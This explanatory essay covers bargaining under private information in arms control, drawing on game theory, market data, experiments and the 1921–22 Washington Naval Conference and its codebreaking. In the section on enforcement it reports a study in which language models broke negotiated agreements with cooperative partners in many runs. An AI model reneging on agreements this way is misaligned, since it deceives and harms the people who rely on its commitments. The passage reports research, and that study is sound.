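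With these numbers, neither state arms in 77% of cases, one arms alone in 16%, and both arm in 7%. As states that always want to arm become rarer, the chance of an arms race approaches zero. But each side may instead ignore what the other says, in which case neither has any reason to choose its words carefully and the arms race remains certain.

Baliga and Sjöström use British diplomacy to illustrate the types. In 1912, Britain sincerely sought naval restraint, but Germany took a hawkish line. In 1935, Germany agreed to limit its fleet to 35% of Britain's, though Hitler did not intend to keep the agreement. These cases show that states behave as the model describes, but not how often a peaceful announcement is sincere. The model also requires that few states want to arm regardless. If striking or arming first brings a large advantage, most states will want to do so whatever their rival says.

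The two states in this model have only one agreement to consider, that neither arms, but in the inspections treaty they also disagree about the number of inspections. Every host would say whatever led to the lowest demand, so the demanding state would learn nothing from the host's statement. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that even seeming eager for arms control invites the other side to demand political concessions in return. Similarly, he argues that the more Americans stress the importance of the crisis hotline between Washington and Beijing, the more useful it becomes for China to show resolve by not answering.

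### Restraint that costs something

A state can make its claims more believable by taking an action that a less cooperative state would lose too much by copying. Suppose any state gains 3 units from convincing a rival to sign a treaty. Halting missile tests for a year loses 1 unit for a state that would keep the treaty, and 4 for a state that plans to cheat and needs the tests. Only the honest state gains overall from the halt, so the rival can believe it. If the cheating state lost only 2 units, it would halt its tests too, and the rival would learn nothing. The difference between the two states' losses therefore matters more than the size of the sacrifice, and the same is true of a pause in AI development.

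*Arms Races and Cooperation*, by George Downs, David Rocke and Randolph Siverson, compares such unilateral action with formal negotiation and with tacit bargaining, in which each side adjusts its armament to the other's without a written agreement. It considers misrepresentation, poor intelligence, misinterpretation and weak control, all of which can undermine a halt in testing. The rival's intelligence service may not notice the halt, or may attribute it to a shortage of money. The navy may carry out a test that the government had forbidden. The examples come from arms races that did not end in war, so they provide little evidence of how dangerous restraint is when a rival exploits it.

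A host that stops testing to prove its good faith may also unintentionally suggest that it badly wants a treaty, and the demanding state may then ask for more inspections. Restraint can therefore make the demanding state think a zone is more likely to exist, but leave the host with worse terms within it.

### What a mediator can add

If a mediator knows only what the two sides tell it, they have the same reasons to mislead it as to mislead each other, even when they speak to it in private. *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay 2010) gives an example in which one country makes a final demand to another, whose cost of war is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. The first country has a probability p of winning a war, and its own cost of war is 0.1. A demand of p + 0.1 is sure to be accepted. A demand of p + 0.5 leads to war half the time but yields p + 0.2 on average, so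 the country takes the risk.

A mediator could prevent this war if it could learn the rival's true cost and report it, but a rival with a cost of 0.5 would gain 0.4 by claiming a cost of 0.1. The rival would therefore lie to a mediator that passed on what it heard, and the first country would ignore a mediator known to distort its reports. Fey and Ramsay prove that when the private information is about costs or resolve, no mediator can solve this problem without outside information, whatever its bias and however often it relays messages between the two sides.

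A mediator with its own sources of information can do better. During the 1990 crisis between India and Pakistan, the American envoy Robert Gates shared conclusions from US intelligence and war games with both governments to persuade them that neither would benefit from a war. Fey and Ramsay also reanalysed 688 disputes between states that an earlier researcher had used to show that mediation works. They found no significant effect for mediators who only carried information and had no outside sources. This fits the theory, but mediators probably take on the more difficult disputes, so the comparison may underestimate what they achieve.

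*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) shows that when the secret is military strength, however, a mediator can help by withholding some of what it hears. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1, and a war would destroy a fifth of it. Each state is equally likely to be strong or weak. In a war, equally matched states would receive 0.4 each, while a strong state would take 0.64 from a weak one and leave it 0.16. An equal split doesn't always avoid war, because a strong state that doesn't know its opponent's strength expects 0.52 from fighting, more than the 0.5 it would get from the split.

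If both states announced their strength openly, a strong state facing a weak one would insist on 0.64. Weak states would then want to pretend to be strong. Discouraging this would require two states that both claimed to be strong to fight 82% of the time, and the overall risk of war would be 21%.

A mediator can lower that risk to 14%. It hears each state in private and proposes an equal split if both are weak. If one is strong and the other weak, it proposes 0.64 for the strong state 69% of the time and an equal split otherwise. If both are strong, it proposes an equal split 43% of the time and otherwise abandons the talks, which leads to war. A strong state offered an equal split puts the chance that its opponent is weak at 42%, so it expects exactly 0.5 from a war and can accept. Weak states now risk less by admitting their weakness, so the mediator needs fewer wars to deter them from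 lying.

Hörner and colleagues find that an arbitrator with the power to enforce its decisions could do no better than their mediator. But the mediator must be willing to give up in more than half of the cases where both states are strong, even though an equal split would suit both. If the mediator always tried again, states would face no penalty for lying. Hörner and colleagues accept that mediation may be no better than direct talks if the mediator can't commit to giving up.

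Their result is compatible with Fey and Ramsay's because what a state can expect from war depends on its rival's strength but not on its rival's costs. Keeping a strong state unsure about its rival's strength can therefore make it accept less, whereas uncertainty about the rival's costs doesn't change its limit.

Zhang (2017), in *Resolving Informational Inefficiencies In Bilateral Trade*, shows that a broker with imperfect information about the two sides' values can sometimes arrange every worthwhile sale between private parties, because it can respond differently to the same claims when its own evidence differs. The impossibility theorem rules this out for a broker who knows only what the parties say. A neutral state with good satellites might act as the informed broker in arms control, but each rival would have to trust both its evidence and its impartiality.

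Mediators may also help governments that don't yet know their own limits. *Shuttle Diplomacy* (Gottardi and Mezzetti, 2024) models a mediator who visits each party in turn, helps it discover in private what a settlement is worth to it, and proposes terms along the way. This gradual procedure always leads to an efficient settlement, while a mediation that happens all at once cannot guarantee one. It is more useful to a government whose ministries are still arguing over how many inspections they could accept than to one that worked out its limit before the talks began.

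### Comparing sealed numbers

Two states could give their limits to a neutral party that announces only whether they overlap. They could also do this without a neutral party by using secure computation, a branch of cryptography in which two computers exchange encrypted messages to compute a result without revealing either side's input to the other. A common introductory example is two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their wealth. For a treaty, the result would be "yes" if the least the demanding state would accept is no more than the most the host would allow.

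This protects the numbers, but neither cryptography nor a neutral party can check that a number is the state's true limit. Suppose both limits are uniform from 0 to 10, the device sets the treaty at the midpoint whenever the numbers overlap, and the host enters its limit honestly. A demanding state with a limit of 2 compares two entries:

| Number entered | Chance of a treaty | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
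| 2 (honest) | 80% | 1.60 |
| 4.67 | 53% | 2.13 |

Each side does better by entering an exaggerated number, and encryption doesn't change that. If both sides exaggerate as in the earlier sealed-offer equilibrium, a "yes" from the device proves that a zone exists. But the device would report "no" in 23 cases out of 32, and a zone would still exist in 7 of those 23, or about 30%.

Encrypting the offers helps when the talks fail. Open offers reveal both limits, which tempts the states to reopen the talks. With encrypted offers, neither state learns how close they came, so both can more easily commit to a single attempt. When the talks succeed, the offers don't stay secret, because each side can work out the other's number from its own and the midpoint.

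The device could instead report only whether the numbers overlap and leave the terms to negotiation. If both states entered their true limits, the result would save them from pointless talks, but a "yes" would not help a demanding state with a limit of 2 choose its demand. Its best final offer would still be six inspections, because hosts with limits below 2 would have refused that offer anyway. The state would learn more by entering six in the test, since a "yes" would then show that the host could accept six. If it could repeat the test, four well-chosen numbers would narrow the host's entry to a range 0.625 inspections wide. A host that foresaw this would enter a lower number.

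It is safer to ask whether both sides would accept a particular treaty, such as one with five inspections. Each side secretly enters "yes" or "no", and the device reports only whether both said yes. If the question is asked only once and no further talks follow, neither side gains by lying, for the same reason that a number fixed in advance encourages honesty. A state that says yes reveals nothing to a rival that says no, because the result is negative either way. This removes much of the danger of seeming eager that Weisiger describes. But the test misses half of the feasible treaties in the uniform example, and if the states expect a second question with a different number, they again have a reason to hold out.

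### Changing the deal

Delay, signals and sealed tests mostly help the sides find a zone that already exists. A mediator that controls what a state knows about its rival's strength can also change what that state will accept. If no zone exists and better information wouldn't create one, the states have to change what they are bargaining over to reach a deal.

Adding an issue can create a zone when the two sides value it differently. Suppose the demanding state needs at least six inspections and the host accepts at most four. The demanding state then offers to close a radar station near the host's border. It values the station at one inspection, so its minimum rises to seven, while the host values the closure at four, so its maximum rises to eight. Both sides would then accept seven or eight inspections. If the demanding state valued the station at three inspections, its minimum would be nine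 and the zone would still be empty.

Each side now has two secrets, so a wider zone may be no easier to find. Figueroa and Skreta show that the effect depends on who controls the issues and on whether they are complements or substitutes. Their model has two different assets and allows payments in money. The assets are complements if they are worth more together than separately, and substitutes if they are worth less.

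| | One side owns both assets | Each side owns one asset |
|---|---|---|
| Complements | Full efficiency is impossible | Possible for some priors |
| Substitutes | Possible for some priors | Full efficiency is impossible |

When each side holds one part of a valuable pair, each might either buy the other's part or sell its own, so it has less incentive to exaggerate. Two states that each own half of the sensors needed for a joint warning system are in roughly this position. The same reasoning does not apply to a host that controls access to both its missile factories and its warhead plants. If inspecting one is of little use without the other, adding the second to the deal only makes the original problem larger. The result for substitutes under a single owner depends on the possibility that owning both assets is a burden, as with patents that carry maintenance fees, so it may not apply to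 many weapons.

Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 2007 that linking many similar decisions can bring the outcome close to full efficiency. If two states had a hundred comparable disputes, a rule could cap how many each may call vital at the number expected from prior beliefs. Each state would then have to use that label only for the disputes that mattered most to it. Arms talks rarely have enough independent issues for this to work.

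Linkage can also eliminate a zone. Weisiger notes that American officials would not want to make concessions that helped Russia win in Ukraine in exchange for arms control, while some Russian officials might want to withhold arms control as a bargaining chip for talks on Ukraine. If one side insists on linking the two issues, the sides may fail to agree on nuclear terms that both would otherwise have accepted.

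Contingent terms can widen the zone when the sides make different forecasts, as in the earlier treaty with two inspections in an ordinary year and eight in a year with an alarm. A host's response to such terms can also reveal its plans. Suppose an honest host expects an alarm in 10% of years, a host that plans to cheat expects one in 70%, and neither will accept more than four inspections a year on average. The honest host signs because it expects an average of 2.6 inspections a year, while the host that plans to cheat expects 6.2 and refuses.

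This sorting can remove the demanding state's reason to sign. A demanding state that needs six inspections on average might sign because it thinks the chance of an alarm is 70%. If the host's acceptance convinces it that the true figure is 10%, it now expects only 2.6 inspections. It will still want the treaty only if it also decides that an honest host needs fewer inspections. Contingent terms therefore widen the zone more reliably when the two sides interpret the same evidence differently than when one of them knows something the other doesn't.

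A short treaty mainly helps the sides find a zone, because each has less to gain by holding out. Fearon points out that governments quickly agree on joint action in currency markets, which may last only weeks, while border disputes can continue for decades. He offers this as a rough comparison rather than a test, since border disputes differ from currency agreements in many other ways. But as a short treaty nears its end, a state has less future cooperation to lose by cheating, and each renewal gives both sides another chance to hold out.

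An exit clause can change the limits themselves. Suppose a host thinks it has an 80% chance of gaining 2 units a year from a ten-year treaty and a 20% chance of losing 12 a year because a new threat appears. Without an exit clause, it expects to lose 8 units over the decade (0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 120), so it refuses. If it can leave after the first year, it expects to gain 13.6 (0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 12).

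The other side bears the risk of that exit. If the treaty is worth 3 units a year to the demanding state, and that state would lose 50 units if the host left because it had already cut its own forces, it still expects to gain 14.6 units overall and can sign. If it would lose 150 units instead, it expects to lose 5.4 overall and will refuse the clause that persuaded the host to sign. The vulnerable states in Urpelainen's model face this risk. A longer notice period would give them time to rebuild their forces, but it would also keep the host in a harmful treaty for longer.

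## What experiments and market data show

In theory, negotiators will miss some deals that both sides would have accepted. It is hard to measure how often this happens because failed talks rarely reveal either side's limit. Some researchers estimate the limits from thousands of similar negotiations. Others assign the limits themselves in laboratory experiments.

### Used-car auctions

Larsen studied about 265,000 attempts to sell cars at six American auction houses between 2007 and 2010. The buyers were used-car dealers, and the sellers were other dealers or large fleet owners such as banks and rental companies. Each seller set a secret price, and the buyers then bid against one another. If the highest bid was below the secret price, the highest bidder could bargain with the seller by telephone, with the bid as the opening offer. The two took turns accepting, giving up or naming another price.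 Each side knew what the car was worth to them but could only estimate the other's limit.

The secret price was a negotiating position rather than a true limit. For dealers' cars, about three quarters of all attempts to sell ended with the seller's first response to a bid below the secret price. The seller accepted the bid in 77% of those cases.

Larsen therefore had to infer the limits from what people did. In an ascending auction, the bidding stops when the second-highest bidder drops out, so the final price is roughly the most that bidder would pay. From many final prices and the likely number of bidders, Larsen could work out how buyers' limits varied. Sellers' first responses to the bid gave a rougher estimate of their limits. A seller who accepts $6,000 has a limit of $6,000 or less, one who walks away has a limit of $6,000 or more, and one who asks for more could have a limit above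 or below that. When the bid was $1,000 below the price predicted from the car's characteristics, the responses implied that between 56% and 80% of sellers had a limit below the bid. This method can show how many failed talks had a bargaining zone, but it can't identify which ones did.

For cars sold by dealers, 65% of talks ended in a sale, but a bargaining zone existed in 82% to 87% of them. So a deal was possible in about half to two thirds of the talks that failed. The two sides lost 17% to 23% of the possible gains, which averaged between $2,442 and $5,045 per negotiation.

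Nearly all of this loss was avoidable. Larsen calculated that under the best procedure Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem allows, the two sides would lose only $9 to $59 per negotiation, less than 3% of the possible gains. That procedure would still miss some deals, but only ones with small gains. In the inspections treaty with uniform limits, even the best procedure loses 16% of the possible gains. The loss is larger because half of all pairs of limits leave no bargaining zone, whereas most sellers at the auctions valued their cars well below what a typical buyer would pay.

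The rest of the loss could have several causes. The traders may have reached one of the less efficient equilibria, or taking turns to make offers may be a poor procedure. The best procedure may also be impractical, since everyone would need to know exactly how limits are distributed. Larsen's data can't distinguish between these explanations. He adds that they all stem from private information, so much of the loss might disappear if each side knew the other's limit.

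Larsen's estimates imply that a much simpler procedure, a single final offer by the seller, would have come close to the best one. It would have secured 96% to 99% of the possible gains, compared with 73% to 86% for a final offer by the buyer. Buyers' limits varied less than sellers', so a seller could ask for a high price with less risk of asking too much. In arms control, this suggests that the side whose limit is harder to guess should make the final offer, though it would also take most of the gains.

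The auction helped too, because it matched each seller with the most eager bidder and kept the price from falling below that bidder's bid. Larsen estimates that the two sides would have lost 39% to 45% of the possible gains if sellers had bargained with random buyers instead.

Larsen, Lu and Zhang, in *Intermediaries in Bargaining*, analysed tens of thousands of telephone negotiations over used cars, each mediated by an employee of a third-party company. High-performing mediators were 22% more likely to close a deal than low performers. They helped buyers and sellers agree faster, rather than pushing them to continue when they disagreed. Good mediators may know the market well enough to have the kind of outside information that Fey and Ramsay consider necessary.

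### Online bargaining

Freyberger and Larsen (2024), in *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, studied the same question using 12,012 eBay negotiations over 36 products in 2012 and 2013. The buyers were mostly ordinary consumers, and the sellers were a mix of individuals and businesses. The seller posted a price, the buyer made an offer, and each side could make up to three offers in total. Each side again knew only its own limit.

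Inexperienced consumers may not bargain as theory predicts, so Freyberger and Larsen made weaker assumptions about how consumers behave. With these assumptions, they could estimate only a lower bound on the share of feasible deals that the two sides failed to reach. The bound was 37% for the median product and ranged from 18% to 54% across products.

These figures are shares of feasible deals, whereas Larsen's best-known result for used cars is a share of failed talks. The table gives both measures, calculated from the published estimates, with a popular mobile phone as the eBay example:

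| | Cars sold by dealers | Cars sold by fleet owners | Phone on eBay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks that ended in a sale | 65% | 66% | 28% |
| Talks with a bargaining zone | 82–87% | 86–89% | at least 51% |
| Feasible deals missed | 21–26% | 23–26% | at least 46% |
| Failed talks in which a deal was possible | 49–64% | 58–69% | at least 32% |

The minimum share of missed deals was lower for new products than for used ones, and lower when sellers gave eBay secret prices for automatically accepting or declining offers. Messages between the two sides made no statistically significant difference. More experienced buyers, and sellers with more reviews, appeared to miss more deals. These are only correlations, and experienced traders may hold out longer because they know another buyer or another phone will soon come along.

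### Talking before naming a number

In a laboratory, the experimenter knows both sides' limits and can count missed deals. Roy Radner and Andrew Schotter used this advantage in *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* (1989) to test the split-the-difference rule for sealed offers in eight experiments. Participants captured a large share of the possible gains. Their offers roughly followed the linear strategies described earlier, which in the uniform example produce 84% of the possible gains but only 56% of the feasible deals. People can therefore capture a large share of the gains while missing many deals.

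Bargainers do better when they can talk before making offers. Valley, Thompson and colleagues (2002), in *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games*, found that buyers and sellers who did so captured more of the gains from trade than any equilibrium of the game without talk would allow, especially when they met face to face. Pairs often agreed on a single price that reflected both sides' values, and both submitted it.

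In the inspections treaty, suppose the demanding state needs at least three inspections and the host accepts at most five. With the linear strategies, the two sides fail to reach a deal when the zone is this narrow. If both disclose their limits and agree to submit four, they sign a treaty and each gains 1. Neither can then do better by submitting a different number. But if the host had earlier falsely claimed a limit of four, they would have agreed on 3.5, and its gain would have risen to 1.5.

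Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem covers procedures that include talk, so people can do better than its bound only by departing from its assumptions. Larsen cites an argument by Max Bazerman and colleagues that negotiators may care about each other's gains or be unable to imitate someone with a different limit. *Dyadic processes of disclosure and reciprocity in bargaining*, by McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman, compared face-to-face talk, written messages and no communication in a similar game. As its title suggests, it emphasises disclosures that the other side reciprocates. Talk may therefore work because people are more honest than their own interests require, which is risky for rival governments to rely on.

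In a laboratory experiment, Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2023) had participants bargain over several issues at once. They often traded the most valuable set of issues despite their limited information, as long as they could make deals on bundles of issues. More information raised the rate of agreement when the possible gains were small. When the gains were large, it could lower the rate, because people took more risks and disagreed about what was fair.

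### How negotiators misjudge the zone

People who reach a deal tend to underestimate how much room they had. Larrick and Wu reported this in *Claiming a large slice of a small pie* (2007), based on three studies of bargaining over how to divide a fixed gain. According to *Most People Don't Bargain as Well as They Think They Do* (Medical Xpress, 2007), the participants were students who were paid to estimate the other side's limit accurately. On average, they thought they had captured 56% to 72% of the available gain. The actual average across buyers and sellers was 50%, as it must be when the two shares in each deal add up to 100%.

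Larrick and Wu attribute negotiators' overestimates of their share of the bargaining zone to uneven feedback: negotiators find out when they ask for too much, but not when they ask for too little. Suppose the demanding state needs at least three inspections and the host accepts at most seven. If the demanding state thinks the host would accept nine, it asks for nine, is refused and lowers its estimate. If it thinks the host would accept only five, it asks for five and gets them. The host has no reason to mention that it would have accepted seven, so the demanding state believes it won the whole zone when it won only half.

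This selection effect can create a bias even when the initial errors are balanced. Suppose demanding states are equally likely to start with estimates of 5, 7 and 9 inspections, and refusals lead those who estimated 9 to lower their estimate to 7. The average estimate then falls from 7 to 6.3, and the average estimated width of the zone falls from 4 inspections to 3.3. Experience may not correct this bias, because each successful deal seems to confirm the cautious estimate.

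Underestimating the other side's limit probably makes agreement more likely once talks have started, because the state asks for less. This bias does more harm before talks start. If a demanding state needs six inspections and wrongly thinks the host would accept only five, it may never make an offer and never discover that the host would have accepted seven. The students all had to negotiate, so the studies can't show how often this happens.

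According to the Program on Negotiation's *A Worse Deal than You Think?*, Larrick and Wu also suspect that negotiators overestimate how many mutually beneficial trades they have found. If so, two governments that have agreed on the number of inspections may stop negotiating before they discover that closing a radar station would make both better off.

### Language models as negotiators

Tests with language models can control exactly what each side knows. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues had two copies of the same model negotiate as buyer and seller, and repeated this with ten models. A deal was possible in every case. Beforehand, each copy learned either nothing about the other's limit, only that a bargaining zone existed, or the exact limit. Each negotiation scored 1 for an even split of the gains, 0.75 for a 75–25 split and 0 for no deal.

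In talks of up to six messages, GPT-6 Sol's average score rose from 0.71 to 0.83 when the models were told the exact limits instead of only that a bargaining zone existed. The same change cut GPT-5.1's score by 0.2, to 0.57, and Grok 4.7's by more than half a point, to 0.17. A score of 0.17 could mean that one side usually took about 95% of the gains, or that many talks failed. Erdogan and colleagues report that Grok's agreements became less balanced. For some models, then, a device that revealed only whether the two limits overlapped would have led to better results than full disclosure.

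Erdogan and colleagues also tested auctions in which three buyers and three sellers each submitted a single price. When the models had everyone's exact limits instead of only the ranking of those limits, Claude Opus 5.5's share of the possible gains fell from 95% to 64%. The models demanded more, and fewer of their prices overlapped.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models over supply contracts. The buyer had private information about demand, and the seller knew only the probabilities. The models agreed in 98.9% of talks, but took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium. Under the delay penalties that Liang and Xu assumed, the models lost 21% to 34% of the possible gains through delay. The weakest models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of talks, so a high rate of agreement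 can include deals that one side should have refused.

Both sets of results vary greatly with the model, and Liang and Xu found that the instructions strongly affected how the two sides divided the gains. The tests are more relevant to people who might delegate negotiations to such systems than to people studying how governments bargain.

### From traders to governments

Governments have far more at stake than car dealers, but their negotiators may still miss possible deals. Larsen compares his results with research on seventeenth-century ransoms for Spaniards captured by North African pirates, which found that the two sides lost 14% of the possible gains. A worse no-agreement outcome widens the bargaining zone and makes a deal easier to find, but it can also tempt a state to ask for more if it thinks its rival is desperate.

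Other differences between markets and diplomacy could make the market figures too low or too high for governments. Dealers trade similar cars every week and can learn what other dealers usually accept, whereas two governments may negotiate a particular kind of treaty only once in a generation. Governments also can't hold an auction to find a more willing rival. Larsen's estimate for random buyers, a loss of 39% to 45%, may therefore fit governments better than his main result, though it relies on extrapolation from the auction data. But governments can return to the talks for years, so the share of individual talks that fail may overstate how often rivals miss a treaty for good.

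Larsen's finding that most of the loss was avoidable may not hold for arms control. He assumes private values, which is reasonable for these cars because the auction houses required sellers to disclose information about quality, and the sellers usually had not driven the cars. A secret about military strength, however, changes both sides' limits. In the earlier example with a weak or strong state, even the best procedure left a one-in-three risk of war.

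The need for domestic approval may remove much of the benefit of face-to-face talk. Two people in a laboratory can submit a number as soon as they agree on it, but a diplomat has to bring it home to ministers and legislators who took no part in the talks and may have a different idea of a fair deal. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, studied negotiators who faced a strike, costly to both sides, if they failed to settle. Each side's idea of a fair settlement favoured itself, and strikes lasted longer when this bias was stronger. Background information about the dispute increased the bias, while bargaining reduced it. Legislators who only read about the talks may not change their minds in the same way.

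Traders can also count on someone to enforce their deals. An auction house can bar a dealer who breaks its rules, and an experimenter pays out whatever the participants agree. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested language models without this support, having them negotiate supply contracts and then decide whether to honour them. The models broke their agreements with cooperative partners in 16% to 90% of runs, depending on the setting, but in only 2.8% to 13.1% when they had direct instructions or institutional incentives to comply. The market studies measure only whether people reach a deal, but the risk of cheating can affect that too, because a government that expects its rival to cheat may refuse terms it would accept from a reliable partner.

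Both market studies also leave out people who never started to bargain. Freyberger and Larsen count only cases in which a buyer made an offer, and the negotiations Larsen studied all began with a bid. If two governments never open talks because each wrongly thinks the other would refuse any acceptable terms, a count of failed negotiations would omit the treaty they missed.

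## Arms negotiations in which the limits were later revealed

Experimenters know the limits of the students they study because they assign them. For governments, historians can use the written instructions sent to negotiators, once these become public, to compare what a state demanded with what it was prepared to accept. The table makes this comparison for two naval conferences and for the talks on banning nuclear tests.

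| | Washington, 1921–22 | London, 1930 | Test ban, to 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening demands | United States: 60% of the American battle fleet for Japan. Japan: 70% | United States: 60% in smaller warships too. Japan: 70% | United States: about 20 inspections a year in 1960. Soviet Union: 3 |
| Private instructions | Japan: 65%, then 60% with a freeze on Pacific fortifications, then plain 60% | Japanese navy: hold out for 70%. Japanese politicians: get the best deal available | United States: 7 in public by 1963, apparently 6 in private. Soviet Union: 3, then none |
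| What the other side believed | The Americans expected Japan to accept 60% | The British knew that Japan was divided but wanted a treaty | Khrushchev thought 3 would satisfy Washington. Washington treated 3 as a starting point |
| Outcome | 60%, a freeze, and one extra battleship for Japan | 60% in heavy cruisers on paper, almost 70% in practice | A ban on all tests except those underground, with no inspections |

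### Washington, 1921–22

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building large battleships. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington on November 12, 1921, by proposing that they stop for ten years. They would also scrap 30 American, 23 British and 25 Japanese capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers), including some still under construction. Japan would be limited to 60% of the American tonnage. Coe and Vaynman point out that outsiders could follow the construction of a battleship. The treaty therefore needed no inspectors, and the ratio became the main dispute.

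Japan asked for a ratio of 70%. Its naval advocates saw that figure as essential to national security and a matter of prestige, according to Webster's *British Signals Intelligence and the London Naval Conference, 1930*. Hughes replied that he had based Japan's ratio on the existing fleets rather than choosing it himself. In a November telegram, published by the Office of the Historian as *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, he argued that a strict count would give Japan closer to 50% and called 60% essential.

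The Japanese didn't know that the Americans were reading their telegrams. Herbert Yardley ran a codebreaking office in New York, later known as the American Black Chamber, which the State and War Departments funded jointly. The telegram that made it famous left Tokyo on November 28. As Markle (1985), in *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference*, describes it, the Japanese government told its delegation to avoid a clash with the United States and Britain, and set out four positions in order of preference:

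1. Japan has 70% of the American tonnage.
2. Japan has 65%.
3. Japan has 60% but keeps the new battleship *Mutsu* in place of an older ship, and the powers reduce their Pacific fortifications or leave them as they are.
4. Japan accepts Hughes's original 60%, which the delegation should avoid if possible.

Yardley's staff received, decoded and translated the telegram on December 2, according to *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, a National Security Agency history. The Americans could not have learned of these fallbacks just before the conference, when a short US Army account says they learned Japan's instructions, because the fallbacks respond to a proposal that Hughes had not yet made. The Black Chamber did read an October 20 telegram with Japan's opening position, but it mentioned only a "proper ratio", without a number.

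### What the freeze on fortifications added

Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, who led the Japanese delegation, raised the issue of fortifications himself, first with Arthur Balfour, the chief British delegate, on December 1, and then with Hughes and Balfour together the next day. Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that an official read out the minutes at a State Department meeting in 1936. Kato had asked for help in justifying 60% to the Japanese public. He explained that news of American fortifications in the Pacific alarmed people in Japan, so it would help if the United States agreed not to strengthen its bases in Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii. Hughes answered that he could consider this only if Japan accepted the rest of the American plan, including a four-power treaty on the Pacific.

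The idea had already appeared in October, when the Waikato Times' *Pacific Problems* (1921) carried a report from Tokyo that Japan might suspend some of its fortifications if the United States abandoned its bases. An American military intelligence summary from the same month ranked the fortifications above the fleet ratio among Japan's aims.

Japan could move forces around the western Pacific faster than its rivals could, and a freeze on island fortifications preserved that advantage. The United States gave up much less. Its navy wanted to build fortifications, but Senate leaders had told the American delegation that Congress would not pay for them. The freeze was therefore the kind of added issue that can widen a bargaining zone.

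By December 12, Japan had accepted 60%. Hughes had kept Hawaii out of the freeze, which covered Guam, the Philippines and Hong Kong. He and Balfour then let Japan keep the *Mutsu*. In return, the United States kept two modern battleships and gave up two older ones, and Britain could build two new ships if it scrapped four others. The ratio stayed the same, but all three fleets were stronger than under Hughes's plan.

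Some American critics thought Japan had won. In Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), one of them dismisses the argument over 60% or 70% as cover for Japan's real objective. This probably goes too far, because the Japanese government argued over the ratio for weeks and its instructions included the freeze only as compensation for accepting 60%.

It is less clear whether Japan would have signed without the freeze. Capistrano (2022), in *Far Eastern questions*, argues that none of the Washington treaties could have emerged without a settlement covering several issues. He worked mainly from British archives because the pandemic kept him from using Japanese and American ones. The fourth Japanese position suggests that a bargaining zone existed even on the ratio alone, though Kato would have had great trouble defending the result at home.

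The powers had agreed to the freeze before settling which territories it covered. Their joint statement of December 15 exempted "the islands composing Japan proper", a phrase Kato had deliberately avoided defining. In January, the British and Americans insisted that the freeze cover Amami-Oshima and the Bonin Islands, which Japan considered part of its home territory. Kato told his government that it could accept, refuse, or refuse and withdraw its consent to 60%. He considered only acceptance practical, since Japan badly needed the freeze and would lose it if the bargain collapsed.

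The freeze still had bargaining value in 1936, when Britain suggested renewing it. By then Japan had left the naval talks. An American general told a State Department meeting that the Philippines were indefensible, and an admiral noted that the United States had held them for 38 years without fortifying them. Keeping the freeze would therefore have required little of the United States, but the officials opposed renewal because they saw no reason to give Japan something it wanted without getting anything in return.

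### Whether the codebreakers decided the terms

The main evidence that the codebreakers made a difference is that Japan gave way about a week after the Americans read its fallback positions. According to *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, Hughes had only to keep pressing. Yardley compared the talks to stud poker, which he thought easy once a player has seen the opponent's hidden card. In a commentary published with Webster's documents, the historian John Ferris writes that knowing Japan's lowest ratio helped the Americans force Japan down from 70% to 60%, a difference that sailors on both sides thought would matter in a war.

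NSA's *Yardley and Yap* credits the same office with helping the United States in a dispute over Yap, a Pacific island where several telegraph cables met. The decrypts showed that Japan was eager to settle if the United States respected Japan's legal control of the island, and that Britain and France were losing interest in supporting Japan. Hughes obtained the cable rights he wanted.

The first argument against the decrypts' influence is that Hughes's position was consistent. He proposed 60% on November 12 and called it essential a week later. On November 27, the day before the Japanese government sent its fallback positions, he told his ambassador in Tokyo that he would stand by the proposal. Markle concludes that the decrypts confirmed Hughes's plan more than they changed it.

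Hughes had other evidence that Japan would yield. On November 17, Kato told reporters that Japan should have "slightly greater than sixty per cent". Warren, the American ambassador, reported on November 23 that the Japanese government strongly wanted an agreement and probably wouldn't support Kato if he took an extreme position. In early December, he added in *The Ambassador in Japan (Warren) to the Secretary of State* that members of Japan's Privy Council understood that their government would not insist on 70%. At about the same time, *Washington Conference* (1921), in the Hokitika Guardian, a small-town New Zealand newspaper, reported that a Japanese advisory council had approved 60%. Ferris notes that *The New York Times* had guessed Japan's limit too.

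The value of a decrypt depends on what its reader already believes. Suppose a treaty at 60% was worth 12 units to the United States, a treaty at 65% was worth 7, and failure was worth 0. If Hughes thought Japan had a 35% chance of accepting 60% and a 90% chance of accepting 65%, offering 65% would yield 6.3 units on average, compared with 4.2 for offering 60%. Reading in the telegram that Japan would accept 60% would then change his offer and gain him 5 units. But if newspapers and his ambassador had already raised his estimate of the chance that Japan would accept 60% to 70%, offering 60% would yield 8.4 on average, so he would hold out for it with or without the telegram.

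His November messages suggest that he was already in the second position. He shows no interest in 65% in either of them. The final terms are also hard to reconcile with the poker story. Hughes knew from the telegram that Japan might accept 60% with nothing in return, yet he agreed to both the freeze and the *Mutsu*, which is almost exactly Japan's third position. A negotiator making full use of the telegram would have pressed for the fourth.

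Even if the decrypts did not decide the treaty, they may have helped Hughes stay firm at the end of November and the start of December. When Kato claimed on December 2 that the Japanese government and parliament supported 70%, Hughes had good reason to doubt that they would insist on it. That could have mattered if other delegates had begun to press for a compromise.

### London, 1930

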